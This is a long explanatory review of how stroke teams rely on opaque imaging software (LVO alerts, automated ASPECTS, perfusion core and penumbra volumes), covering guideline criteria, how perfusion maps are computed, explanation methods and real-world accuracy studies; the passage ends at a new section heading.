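# Clinician trust in opaque AI outputs during acute stroke decisions

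## What is being decided in an acute stroke, and what does the software supply?

An ischemic stroke begins when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the brain. Tissue beyond the clot runs short of blood and starts to die, some within minutes and the rest over hours, at a pace that varies greatly between patients. In the United States, more than 600,000 people a year have a first ischemic stroke, and almost half of people alive six months after a stroke depend on others for at least one everyday activity. These figures come from the current American Heart Association and American Stroke Association (AHA/ASA) guidance, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026).

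Treatment aims to restore blood flow to the brain (reperfusion). Thrombolysis uses an intravenous drug to dissolve the clot. In thrombectomy, a specialist passes a catheter into a large artery, typically at the groin, steers it to the blocked vessel and pulls the clot out. Thrombectomy mainly targets large vessel occlusions (LVOs), which are clots in the large arteries that supply the brain. The clot is usually in the internal carotid artery, which runs up the neck into the skull, or the middle cerebral artery, which continues from it. Neurologists call the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery M1 and its next branches M2. Thrombolysis alone reopens fewer than 30% of the blockages nearest the start of these arteries, according to the meta-analysis *Endovascular Thrombectomy for Acute Ischemic Stroke Due to Large Vessel Occlusion*.

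Many hospitals now run software that reads brain scans within minutes and reports a suspected blocked artery, a damage score or a volume of dying tissue to the stroke team. Often the team cannot see how the software reached its result. The model may be too complex to follow, the manufacturer may keep the method secret, or the screen may not show the steps. Such outputs are opaque, and clinicians have to decide how much weight to give them while the patient is losing brain tissue.

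### From the door to the treatment

Suppose a 71-year-old woman loses her speech and the use of her right arm. Her husband last saw her well at nine in the morning, and an ambulance brings her to the nearest hospital at eleven. An emergency physician examines her, calls the stroke team and scores her deficit on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which runs from 0 to 42. She scores 16, which indicates a severe stroke.

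The patient goes straight to a plain CT scan, which hospitals should do within about 25 minutes of arrival. The scan's main purpose is to rule out bleeding, which can look the same as a clot at the bedside and which a clot-dissolving drug would make worse. Clinicians also use the scan to grade early damage with ASPECTS, the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score. They start from 10 and subtract a point for each of ten brain regions that already looks abnormal, so a lower score means more damage.

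The thrombolysis decision comes next. A stroke neurologist usually makes it with the emergency physician, at the bedside or over a video link. For eligible patients within 4.5 hours of onset, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend treating as fast as is safely possible, without waiting for CT angiography or CT perfusion, the contrast scans that show the arteries and blood flow through the tissue. This is a class 1 recommendation, the strongest grade on the AHA/ASA scale; 2a is moderate, 2b is weak, and class 3 means the treatment has no benefit or causes harm. The woman gets her drug on the basis of an examination, the time since onset and a plain CT, without software that measures blood flow.

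CT angiography then shows a clot in M1. A radiologist reads the scan, though triage software may already have flagged it. Her hospital does not perform thrombectomy, so the emergency physician or neurologist phones a centre that does, where a neurointerventionalist, who would perform the procedure, accepts or declines her. UChicago Medicine's *Delayed stroke care linked to increased disability risk* reports that more than 40% of people who receive thrombectomy first arrive at a hospital that does not offer it. It also cites registry data from more than 1,900 American hospitals, showing a median stay of nearly three hours at the first hospital before transfer. At that pace she leaves around two o'clock and reaches the second hospital after three, more than six hours after her husband last saw her well.

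Imaging practice changes at six hours, so the thrombectomy team may now want a CT perfusion scan, a rapid series of images taken while contrast passes through the brain. Software uses the scan to estimate the core, which is tissue that is probably already dead, and the penumbra, which is tissue that is short of blood but may still be saved. The mismatch is the difference or ratio between all the poorly supplied tissue and the core, and a large mismatch suggests that some tissue can still be saved. The neurointerventionalist and the neurologist weigh this with her age, deficit and earlier health, and they talk to her husband because she cannot speak for herself. Which of the two doctors makes the final decision varies between hospitals.

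### What a delay costs

No one can ethically randomize patients to wait, so researchers estimate the harm of delay by comparing quick cases with slow ones. Almekhlafi, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Healthy Life-Year Costs of Treatment Speed From Arrival to Endovascular Thrombectomy*, pooled the records of 781 thrombectomy patients from seven randomized trials. Among the 406 whose procedure began within four hours of when they were last known to be well, each additional ten minutes between hospital arrival and arterial puncture was associated with a loss of 1.8 months of healthy life, or 2.2 hours per second. Time before arrival showed no such association, probably because nobody knows exactly when many strokes begin, whereas hospitals record arrival to the minute. The analysis excluded transferred patients.

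For patients treated later, *Time to Treatment in Stroke Thrombectomy and Outcomes* (AURORA Collaborators, 2026) pooled six trials with 505 participants between 6 and 24 hours after onset. Patients who entered the trials later did no worse after thrombectomy, because investigators had chosen most participants using advanced imaging, which picks out people whose strokes progress slowly. But a longer interval between randomization and reperfusion was associated with roughly half the odds of functional independence (adjusted odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.96). The confidence interval is wide and only 266 participants had thrombectomy, but the direction agrees with the early-window result.

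The longest waits occur during transfers. A study published in *The Lancet Neurology* in January 2026 followed more than 20,000 American patients transferred for thrombectomy, and just 26% had left the first hospital within the recommended 90 minutes. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that the adjusted odds of worse disability at discharge were 1.29 times as high for patients who waited 91 to 180 minutes and 1.70 times as high for those who waited more than 270. UChicago Medicine reports that the chance of receiving thrombectomy fell by 29% with the shorter of those delays and 65% with the longer. These figures are probably also odds, and because about three-quarters of the patients had the procedure, the drop in probability would be smaller than the percentages suggest. The data are also observational, and patients who are hard to stabilize may both leave late and fare badly.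 A trial at eight large health systems is now testing whether a programme to shorten time at the first hospital improves outcomes.

Software makers aim to save these minutes, but hospitals can also save them without software. Some take patients with a probable LVO directly to the angiography suite, where the catheter procedure takes place, and skip the usual CT workup. In ANGIOCAT, a single-centre randomized trial of 174 patients, this cut door-to-puncture time from 42 minutes to 18 and improved outcomes. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the practice only a 2b recommendation until other centres confirm the result.

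An early-treated patient loses an average of 2.2 hours of healthy life for each second of delay, so an extra minute spent checking an output loses about five and a half days if all other work stops in the meantime. Usually other work continues, and a nurse can prepare the patient while a neurologist scrolls through the scan. Wrongly turning a patient away does much more harm. In DAWN, one of the two trials that established late thrombectomy, clinicians had to treat only 2.8 patients for one more of them to live independently. A few minutes of scrutiny are therefore easier to justify when the output would lead to a refusal than when it agrees with what the team was about to do.

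### What the software supplies

Five kinds of output reach stroke teams, or may soon reach them. Each bears on a different decision.

| Output | What the team sees | Decision it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected-LVO alert | A notification, often on a phone, that a large artery may be blocked | Whom to call, how soon, and whether to start arranging a transfer |
| Automated ASPECTS | A score from 0 to 10, often with the affected regions marked | Eligibility for thrombectomy |
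| Core and penumbra volumes | Coloured maps, totals in millilitres and a mismatch figure | Thrombolysis after 4.5 hours; thrombectomy after 6 hours |
| Predicted outcome | A probability, for instance of living independently at three months | Thrombectomy where the benefit is in doubt; the talk with the family |
| Written recommendation | A sentence that proposes a treatment or a transfer | Potentially any of the above |

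In the United States, most software that issues stroke alerts is triage software (CADt), which the regulator clears to move urgent scans up the reading list but not to diagnose. A clinician still has to look at the angiogram, because treatment depends on the exact site of the clot. Within six hours, thrombectomy is reasonable (class 2a) for a clot in an M2 branch that feeds at least half of the middle cerebral artery's territory. Prabhakaran and colleagues find no benefit from thrombectomy in smaller M2 branches or in arteries further out. A correct alert can therefore mobilize a team for a patient who should not have the procedure. The absence of an alert also has consequences if a busy hospital has come to treat it as a negative reading.

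An automated ASPECTS bears more directly on the treatment decision because the guideline sorts thrombectomy candidates into bands by that score, and a one-point difference can change a patient's band. Core and penumbra volumes, measured on a different scan, inform the same decision and can determine whether a patient receives late thrombolysis.

Outcome predictions and written recommendations, which so far exist mostly in research, take over more of the decision than the other outputs do. A neurologist who receives a core volume still has to decide what it implies, whereas a recommendation already includes that judgment, along with somebody's view of which risks are worth taking. A predicted outcome falls between the two because it describes what will probably happen to the patient, but a low number can act as advice in a conversation with a frightened family.

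### What the 2026 guideline asks of the software

For endovascular thrombectomy (EVT) between 6 and 24 hours, Prabhakaran and colleagues write that CT perfusion or its MRI equivalents, with automated software analysis, "can be useful in the evaluation for EVT, if immediately available." The wording is permissive and the recommendation is class 2a, although the evidence behind it has the top grade, A, which requires more than one high-quality randomized trial. The class indicates how firmly the writers want clinicians to act on the evidence, and the grade indicates how sure they are of it.

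In the first six hours, the guideline does not require perfusion imaging, because two of the trials that established early thrombectomy, MR CLEAN and THRACE, enrolled patients on the basis of a plain CT and proof of a blocked artery, and those patients benefited. Requiring a perfusion test would only exclude people from a group already known to gain from treatment. The guideline raises the same concern about later hours, because the large-core trials suggest that strict imaging criteria may exclude patients who could benefit.

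The class 1 recommendation for late thrombectomy does not mention perfusion. A patient between 6 and 24 hours qualifies with a clot in the internal carotid artery or M1, an NIHSS score of at least 6, an ASPECTS of at least 6 and little or no disability before the stroke. The woman in the example could meet these criteria without a perfusion scan. In support, Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a pooled analysis by the AURORA group, which found no sign that the treatment effect differed between trials that selected patients by mismatch and trials that used other criteria, two of which did not require perfusion volumes.

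Researchers disagree about whether patients treated late need a mismatch to benefit. *ASPECTS as a surrogate marker of core-perfusion mismatch*, an international cohort study, starts from the position that patients treated late without a mismatch, or in trials that did not select for one, have shown no substantial benefit. This claim covers both thrombolysis and thrombectomy, but the evidence for it is stronger for thrombolysis. The TWIST trial used plain CT alone to select people who woke with a stroke, gave them a clot-dissolving drug, and did not show that it helped (adjusted odds ratio 1.18, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.58). The trial was underpowered, so it does not rule out a benefit. Still, Prabhakaran and colleagues do not recommend plain CT alone for selecting patients for thrombolysis between 4.5 and 24 hours. For late treatment, they support selection by MRI mismatch or automated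 perfusion imaging, both at class 2a.

How much a decision depends on the software therefore varies with the treatment being considered. For thrombolysis in a patient who wakes with a stroke, the automated volumes may be the only route to treatment in a hospital without rapid MRI. The entry criteria of some late-thrombolysis trials specified particular products, such as RAPID in TIMELESS and iStroke in TRACE-III, so their results describe the drug's effects in patients selected by those programs. For thrombectomy of a blocked M1, the examination, plain CT and angiogram may already justify treatment, and the volumes are additional evidence, so a team that lacks the software or has reason to doubt it can still treat. This helps smaller hospitals, since fast automatic processing remains scarce in some regions and outside the most specialized stroke centres.

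### Why a large core no longer settles the matter

Until recently, a large core volume in the software's output usually ruled out thrombectomy, although nobody had tested whether withholding it from these patients was right. According to *Endovascular thrombectomy in acute stroke with a large ischemic core*, the trials that established thrombectomy enrolled patients with small or moderate cores, defined as an ASPECTS of at least 6 or a core volume below a limit that ranged from 31 to 70 mL. About 20% of patients with a clot in the internal carotid artery or M1 have a large core.

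Six randomized trials then tested thrombectomy in patients with large infarct cores, and five reported a benefit for patients with an ASPECTS of 3 to 5 within six hours of onset. Of those patients, 19.5% regained functional independence after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5% after medical treatment alone, so clinicians had to treat about eight patients for one more to regain independence. In earlier trials of patients with smaller cores, roughly half of those treated became independent. Three of the six trials also enrolled patients 6 to 24 hours after onset, and two of them, ANGEL-ASPECT and SELECT2, showed a benefit.

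Prabhakaran and colleagues have turned these results into class 1 recommendations. They recommend thrombectomy within six hours for an ASPECTS of 3 to 10. Between 6 and 24 hours, the recommendation extends to scores of 3 to 5 in selected patients who are under 80 and do not have enough brain swelling to shift its structures. For scores of 0 to 2 within six hours, the recommendation is class 2a and rests mainly on a single trial, LASTE. The LASTE investigators used MRI to select most of the 181 lowest-scoring patients, and MRI picks up early damage that CT misses. A score of 2 on MRI may therefore mean a less injured brain than a score of 2 from software that reads a plain CT.

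DEFUSE 3, the other founding trial of late thrombectomy, had a core ceiling of 70 mL and would have excluded a 70-year-old who arrived ten hours after onset with a core of 80 mL. ANGEL-ASPECT had an entry route for cores above 70 and up to 100 mL, and its patients did better with thrombectomy. The software still measures the same thing, but what the clinician should do with the measurement has changed. A display or hospital protocol that still colours everything above 70 mL red would now mislead a team that took it at face value. Such rules will need regular review because the American Heart Association plans smaller, more frequent guideline revisions, as guideline co-vice chair Kori Zachrison explains in its *Assessing changes, additions to 2026 acute ischemic stroke guideline* (2026).

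The trials also called into question what "core" means. Clinicians had used the word for tissue that could not be saved. Prabhakaran and colleagues now treat dark areas on CT, abnormal MRI signal and low estimates of blood flow as predictors of dead tissue that are "not synonymous with entirely irreversible tissue loss". *Current perspectives on endovascular therapy for large core ischemic stroke* rejects the division of tissue into dead and saved altogether. Follow-up scans show a gradient of injury, from mild scarring to complete liquefaction, so a limit on core volume in millilitres imposes a sharp cutoff on a continuous range of damage.

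Core volume still helps clinicians judge how much a patient stands to gain, what the family should expect and how closely the ward must watch for swelling. *Reperfusion‐Dependent Outcomes After Endovascular Thrombectomy Stratified by NIHSS‐ASPECTS Clinical‐Core Mismatch* reports that, in a registry of 5,448 thrombectomy patients, successful reperfusion was associated with better outcomes at every combination of deficit and ASPECTS. The gain was largest in patients with a severe deficit and a scan that looked undamaged. The paper concludes that mismatch changes the size of the effect and should not decide eligibility. But every patient in the registry had already been selected for thrombectomy, and the study compared successful procedures with failed ones. The argument therefore rests on the randomized trials, and the registry results are consistent with them.

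Some patients may have too much brain damage to benefit from thrombectomy. In patients with at least 26 mL of very dark brain tissue on plain CT, an exploratory analysis of the SELECT2 trial found that thrombectomy had no functional benefit and was associated with more swelling and skull surgery. This volume is a different measurement from the core that perfusion software reports, and later studies have yet to confirm the finding.

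### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Research on how people work with automated systems, most of it outside stroke care, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is how far a clinician believes the software can be depended on, and reliance is the use of its output in a decision. A neurologist who doubts the large vessel occlusion alerts may still phone the transfer centre after each one because hospital protocol requires it. Another may trust the perfusion maps but treat a patient who presents early without waiting for them, as the guideline supports. Surveys of clinicians' trust in a product therefore cannot establish how they use it, and logs of accepted and dismissed alerts are weak evidence of whether they trust it.

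Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Clinicians can rely on the software too much or too little, and more trust helps only if the software is accurate enough to justify it.

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to know which outputs were right, which is easier for some stroke outputs than for others. An expert reading of the angiogram can usually settle whether an alert was correct. A core volume can be checked against a later scan of the finished infarct, but the infarct's size also depends on whether reperfusion worked and how soon. A predicted 20% chance of independence can be tested only across many patients, because either outcome in a single patient is consistent with it. If a team follows a recommendation against thrombectomy, no one sees how the patient would have done with the procedure. Reliance can also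 be inappropriate when the output is accurate, as when the software measures that 80 mL core correctly but the team refuses treatment because of the old ceiling.

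## What exactly is opaque about these outputs?

Clinicians can override a wrong output only if they notice the error, which is harder when they cannot inspect how the software reached it. Stroke software is opaque for three reasons. A neural network may contain millions of learned numbers whose combined effect not even the engineers who trained it can follow. A manufacturer may use a method that an engineer could follow but keep it secret. Finally, the method may be public and readable, but the screen in the emergency department shows only a coloured patch and a total. These problems need different remedies, since no explanation technique will reveal a trade secret and publishing a network's code does not make it readable.

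### Where each output is opaque

The suspected-LVO alert can be opaque in all three ways. *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Morelli, Spallazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly detect blocked arteries on CT angiography with convolutional neural networks, which learn layers of image filters from labelled scans. Such a network contains no explicit rule like "flag the scan if the contrast stops partway along M1".

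Public documents add little explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an LVO alert called Rapid Vessel Occlusion in July 2026, and the clearance file (FDA, 2026) describes the model only as an "AI software algorithm". The file gives the number of scans used in development as 631 in one passage and 6,264 in another, without explaining the difference. Users receive a notification with compressed preview images, which the file describes as unsuitable for diagnosis. For another LVO alert, a record republished by Innolitics specifies low-quality, grayscale, unannotated previews.

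The absence of an alert is harder to interpret, because products cover different arteries. Rapid Vessel Occlusion covers the internal carotid, M1, M2 and the basilar artery at the back of the brain. The Brainomix alert covers only the end of the internal carotid and M1, according to Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, so a missing alert is no evidence against an M2 clot. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that these products cannot rule out an LVO and advised users to find out which vessels theirs was designed to assess. The model can also change after clearance. Rapid Vessel Occlusion was cleared with a plan that lets the company retrain the algorithm on more data without a new application.

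Automated ASPECTS is easier to check. Programs typically align a map of the ten scoring regions with the patient's plain CT, and a trained classifier then judges each region. Some classifiers use decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules. A person can follow one short tree but not a model that averages hundreds of them. Still, if the screen marks the regions that lost points, a radiologist can check each one without knowing how the classifier works, which isn't possible if the screen shows only a total score such as 7.

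Morelli and colleagues explain that current clinical software still computes perfusion maps mainly with preset mathematical formulas. Most perfusion volumes therefore do not come from a neural network, though there are exceptions, such as an MRI program described in *Comparative validation of automated perfusion analysis software for ischemic penumbra estimation* that uses deep learning to outline the core. The volumes are opaque because companies keep parts of their methods secret. *Baseline Cerebral Ischemic Core Quantified by Different Automatic Software* calls RAPID, the program used in DAWN and DEFUSE 3, a "black box server". Its manufacturer has not published the full method, and Viz.ai has not fully disclosed its formulas or cutoffs.

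| Output | Can an expert follow the model? | Is the method public? | What the screen adds to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected-LVO alert | Usually not | Rarely in detail | Preview images, often unmarked |
| Automated ASPECTS | Depends on the classifier | Partly | Often the affected regions |
| Perfusion volumes | Mostly yes, in principle | In outline; details vary by maker | Coloured maps, sometimes quality graphs and warnings |

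### How a scan becomes a volume

During a CT perfusion scan, injected contrast makes blood appear brighter. *Comparative analysis of core and perfusion lesion volumes* compared four programs using scans that passed over a 100 mm section of the head 30 times in 46 seconds. The software corrects for head movement and removes the skull from the images. For each small block of tissue, or voxel, it subtracts the brightness recorded before the contrast arrived, which leaves a curve of contrast concentration over time.

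That curve depends on the tissue's blood supply and on how the contrast reached the brain. A patient with a weak heart may have slow, flat curves everywhere. The software therefore needs a reference curve from a large artery, called the arterial input function. It usually chooses the artery automatically, and a poor choice affects every voxel. VEOcore, the program described in *Perfusion stability in acute stroke*, groups curves by peak time, peak height and position in the head, then ranks the candidates against preset quality criteria.

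The next step is deconvolution, which separates the tissue's own response from the shape of the arriving contrast. Let R(t) be the fraction of contrast still in the tissue t seconds after an imaginary instantaneous injection. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Real contrast arrives over many seconds, so the measured tissue curve C(t) is a sum of overlapping responses:

C(t) = CBF × [AIF(t) ⊗ R(t)]

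Here CBF is cerebral blood flow, AIF is the arterial input function, and ⊗ (convolution) stands for the overlapping sum. The scan supplies C and AIF, and the software has to work backwards from these to CBF and R.

An invented example shows how sensitive this calculation is to noise. Suppose the arterial curve reads 1 in the first second and 10 in the next, and the tissue's true response, already multiplied by its flow, is 0.4 and then 0.2. The tissue curve will read 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, then 1 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.2. Solving backwards from those readings recovers 0.4 and 0.2. But if noise raises the first tissue reading to 0.5, the result is 0.5 and then 4.2 − 10 × 0.5 = −0.8, which would mean a negative amount of contrast.

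Programs suppress such results with a step called regularization. The usual technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), splits the calculation into components and discards the weakest as noise. A strict cutoff produces smoother maps but can remove real signal from tissue with low or late flow, the tissue the stroke team most needs to assess. Bayesian programs instead search for the most plausible response that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises.

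Beyond a clot, blood often arrives late because it detours through neighbouring arteries, called collaterals. Simple SVD can make this delay look like a drop in flow. Some programs therefore shift the arterial curve to match the tissue's timing, and others also model how the contrast spreads out on the way. Morelli and colleagues processed one patient's scan with five of these methods and obtained different core and penumbra volumes. They chose the case for teaching, so it shows that the method can matter but not how often it does.

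The software then maps CBF, which is the peak height of the flow-scaled response, and Tmax, the time at which R peaks. Clinicians often read Tmax as a delay in seconds, although spreading of the contrast and slow passage through the tissue also lengthen it.

Finally, the program applies cutoffs, counts the voxels on the abnormal side of each and multiplies by the volume of a voxel. RAPID counts tissue as poorly supplied if Tmax is above 6 seconds, and as core if CBF is below 30% of normal. Programs also define "normal" differently. According to *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026), RAPID compares each area with the corresponding part of the opposite hemisphere. VEOcore compares it with tissue whose Tmax is under 4 seconds. Morelli and colleagues report different cutoffs in other programs, such as a delay above 3 seconds in MIStar and a flow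 below 25% in one version of Olea's software. They advise against using one program's cutoffs in another.

The choice of cutoff can change the measured volumes considerably. Buoso and colleagues show the scan of a 61-year-old woman with a blocked left M1. The standard settings gave a 40 mL core and 125 mL of poorly supplied tissue. Lowering the Tmax cutoff to 4 seconds raised the volume of poorly supplied tissue to 182 mL, and tightening the flow cutoff to 20% reduced the core to zero.

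### The trial rules and one patient's numbers

DEFUSE 3 enrolled patients 6 to 16 hours after they were last known to be well. A patient qualified if the poorly supplied volume was at least 1.8 times the core, the mismatch between them was at least 15 mL, and the core was below 70 mL.

DAWN enrolled patients 6 to 24 hours after they were last known well and selected them by comparing the core with the deficit found at the bedside, without using the penumbra. Patients aged 80 or over needed an NIHSS score of at least 10 and a core below 21 mL. Younger patients needed either a score of at least 10 and a core below 31 mL, or a score of at least 20 and a core of 31 mL to less than 51 mL.

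Suppose the thrombectomy centre scans the 71-year-old woman whose husband last saw her well at nine in the morning. Its software calculates 98 mL of poorly supplied tissue and a 28 mL core. The ratio is 98 ÷ 28 = 3.5 and the mismatch is 98 − 28 = 70 mL, so she meets the DEFUSE 3 rule. With an NIHSS score of 16, she also meets the DAWN rule. Now suppose a second program calculates the same 98 mL from the same scan, but a 74 mL core. The mismatch of 24 mL still passes, but she fails DEFUSE 3 because the ratio falls to 1.3 and the core exceeds 70 mL. She also fails DAWN.

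A 46 mL gap between programs is large, given that Buoso and colleagues estimate that technical differences cause shifts of up to 15 to 20 mL. Adding 20 mL to her original core would give 48 mL and a ratio of 2.0, so she would still qualify under DEFUSE 3. Her limit under DAWN is 31 mL, so an extra 3 mL would exclude her. The harm from a number clinicians can't check therefore depends heavily on how close the patient is to a limit. Comparisons of programs have found differences in thrombectomy eligibility.

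The rule is transparent because anyone can check the division, but the summary screen gives the neurologist no way to tell whether a core volume of 28 mL or 74 mL is nearer the truth. She would have to know which artery the program chose, how much signal it discarded and how it handled late-arriving contrast. She can still test the number indirectly. A plain CT with almost no visible damage several hours after onset would make a 74 mL core less believable. The larger figure alone would not have to rule out thrombectomy, since the 2026 guideline does not require a perfusion volume for it.

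### What explanation methods can and cannot show

Some models need no separate explanation. Before machine learning became common, clinicians predicted stroke outcomes with point scores such as ASTRAL, which assigns whole-number weights to a few clinical variables (Zihni, McGarry and Kelleher, 2021, *Moving Toward Explainable Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Models*). A neurologist can add up the points herself. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls such models interpretable and uses "explainability" only for techniques applied afterwards to a model that people cannot read. Those techniques approximate the model's behaviour.

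Heat maps are the most familiar technique for images. A common version, Grad-CAM, uses the coarse grids produced by a network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where a learned pattern appears in the image. The method calculates how sensitive the network's score is to each value in a grid and uses the average as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the scan. Warm colours mark areas that pushed the score up.

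A warm patch over the left M1 would show a neurologist where the influential pixels lie, but not whether the network had responded to missing contrast, a calcified artery wall or a scanning artefact. The heat map's grid is also too coarse to trace a clot. Studies outside stroke suggest further caution. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from correctly classified images and still saw signs of artefacts driving 9% of them. In the dental study *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, an automatic quality check rejected the heat-map regions for 647 of 2,285 images because they were tiny or spread along the image border.

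When ASPECTS software shades the insula, the shading is part of its result. A clinician can compare it with the visible tissue, but it does not explain why the software classified the region that way. The red area on a perfusion map is likewise a result, the estimated core, and it depends on every earlier choice in the calculation.

Shapley values suit models that work from a list of patient characteristics, such as models that predict independence at three months. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP, the popular software method for computing them, gives each characteristic a positive or negative share of one prediction.

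A hypothetical model predicts a patient's chance of independence from two inputs, age and NIHSS score. With neither known, it predicts 40%, the average for its reference patients. With only this patient's age, it predicts 30%; with only her NIHSS score, 20%; with both, 16%. Age lowers the prediction by 10 points if it enters first and by 4 if it enters second (from 20% to 16%), so its Shapley value is the average, −7. The NIHSS score lowers it by 20 points if it enters first and by 14 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is −17. The two values add up to the full drop from 40% to 16%.

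The shares always add up correctly, which can make the explanation look more solid than it is. The −7 describes how this model used age relative to these reference patients, and a different reference group would produce a different figure. It does not measure the effect of age on the brain or show that the model lacked important information, such as the patient's dementia. Ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so software often estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

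Prototypes, also called exemplars, show the clinician past cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. A display might put three earlier angiograms with confirmed M1 clots next to the new one. Doctors are used to reasoning from earlier cases, but the network measures similarity using its own learned patterns. The display does not indicate whether the scans match because they show the same blockage or because they came from the same scanner.

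A confidence score is a number attached to the output. If a detector is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 scans that it scores at 0.9 will contain a clot. Networks are not automatically well calibrated, and scores that were accurate at the hospitals that supplied the test scans may not be accurate elsewhere. An unusual scan can receive a high score because the network has never processed a similar one. Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score is an explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* counts confidence ratings as a form of explanation in medical imaging, while other researchers treat them as part of the prediction.

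### What products on the market display

Most cleared products offer none of these explanations, according to *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024), which examined 104 image-reading products that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Triage software made up 59% of them, and a yes-or-no result was by far the most common output. Of the products that gave an explanation, most marked a location, five described a finding in words, five gave a measurement such as its size, and one showed similar cases. None offered a counterfactual, an altered image showing the smallest change that would reverse the result.

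Regulation accounts for much of this opacity. McNamara and colleagues note that triage products do not mark the location of a finding, and that their clearance depends mainly on a study of the software alone, without clinicians. A company that wants its LVO alert cleared as triage software therefore has a reason to leave the angiogram unmarked, even if its network could produce a location. McNamara and colleagues' survey covers all of medical imaging and ends in 2023. It excludes software without deep learning, so it provides little information on perfusion programs.

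Perfusion displays can be more informative. The RAPID report illustrated by Buoso and colleagues includes core and Tmax maps, graphs of the patient's head movement, and volumes at several cutoffs, which let a neurologist see whether a core estimate is stable or disappears when the cutoff changes. The program can also warn about scan quality. One 85-year-old woman had a 21 mL core and a favourable ratio of 3.9, but a yellow warning about the source data and contrast timing meant that someone had to inspect the original curves before relying on either figure.

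## How often is the software wrong, and can a clinician notice?

A stroke team that cannot inspect a program's method can still learn how often the program is right. For LVO alerts, sensitivity is the share of real occlusions that the software flags, and specificity is the share of scans without an occlusion that it leaves unflagged. A clinician looking at a phone instead needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged scans that have no occlusion.

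### Accuracy in ordinary practice

Hospitals don't always get the same results from a product as its manufacturer did in testing before clearance. *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst et al., 2023) compared two cleared LVO products with the original radiology reports at two American stroke centres. At hospital A, the product flagged 85.3% of occlusions in the internal carotid and M1, while the manufacturer claimed a sensitivity of 97%. Its sensitivity fell to 68.5% with M2 included, and to 59.9% across all the large arteries, including those at the back of the brain. At hospital B, the other product flagged 90.7% in the internal carotid and M1, slightly above its manufacturer's figure of 87.8%, but only 59.4% across all the large arteries. The FDA later added the study to its warning letter.

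The American College of Radiology (2023), whose researchers took part in the study, described sensitivity in the internal carotid and M1 as similar to the makers' figures. That description fits hospital B better than hospital A, where the gap was almost 12 percentage points. The radiology report is also an imperfect reference, because if the software flagged a clot that the radiologist had missed, the study counted it as a false alert.

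*Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) tested an Aidoc product on 3,031 emergency CT angiograms from ten hospitals and had specialists reread the disputed scans. The product looks for large-vessel occlusions and for medium-vessel occlusions, which are clots in the smaller branches further out. It flagged 64 of 69 large-vessel occlusions (92.8%) and 121 of 159 medium-vessel occlusions (76.1%), and it raised 11 false alerts among 2,580 scans without an occlusion. The radiologists' routine reports caught 87.0% of the large-vessel occlusions and 79.2% of the medium-vessel occlusions, and chance could explain both differences.

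The true sensitivities are probably lower, because the specialists reread only scans that the software or the radiologist had marked as positive or doubtful. If both missed a clot, the study counted the scan as clear. One of the study's most encouraging results is that the software caught occlusions that radiologists had missed in 42 examinations, but the two appear to complement each other well partly because the study did not count the clots that both missed.

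The software also returned no valid result for 227 scans. If occlusions were as common in those patients as in the rest, about 18 more occlusions went unflagged, which lowers the share flagged from 82% to about 75%. In Kunst's study, the software gave no result for 79 of 704 scans at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B. When a product notifies clinicians only about positive scans, they can't tell from their phones whether a scan was negative or the analysis failed.

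Two Korean studies tested products on patients with a higher rate of LVO. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared both products with the consensus of two neuroradiologists in 176 consecutive patients at a referral centre in Seongnam. One of the paper's authors works for JLK, which makes JLK LVO. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* (Yum, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested JLK LVO on 796 stroke patients from six university hospitals.

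| Study and product | Scans with a result | With an occlusion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | Correct non-alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson and colleagues, Aidoc, large and medium vessels | 2,804 | 8% | 81.7% | 99.6% | 94% | 98.5% |
| Ha and colleagues, RAPID CTA, large vessels and M2 | 176 | 30% | 83% | 89% | 77% | 93% |
| Ha and colleagues, JLK LVO, large vessels and M2 | 176 | 30% | 83% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
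| Yum and colleagues, JLK LVO, large vessels and M2 | 796 | 24% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 75% | 96% |

The predictive values for Andersson and for Yum follow from their published counts and percentages.

*Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 studies with 10,937 patients and found a pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 95%. But sensitivity varied widely between studies of the same product, from 52.2% in a British study to 98.3% in an American one for RAPID, and from 60.6% to 96.3% for Viz LVO. The studies differ in which arteries they counted, and some enrolled only confirmed strokes while others took everyone with suspicious symptoms. A hospital therefore can't infer its own error rate from a single published figure, even for the product it has bought.

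### Clots in smaller arteries

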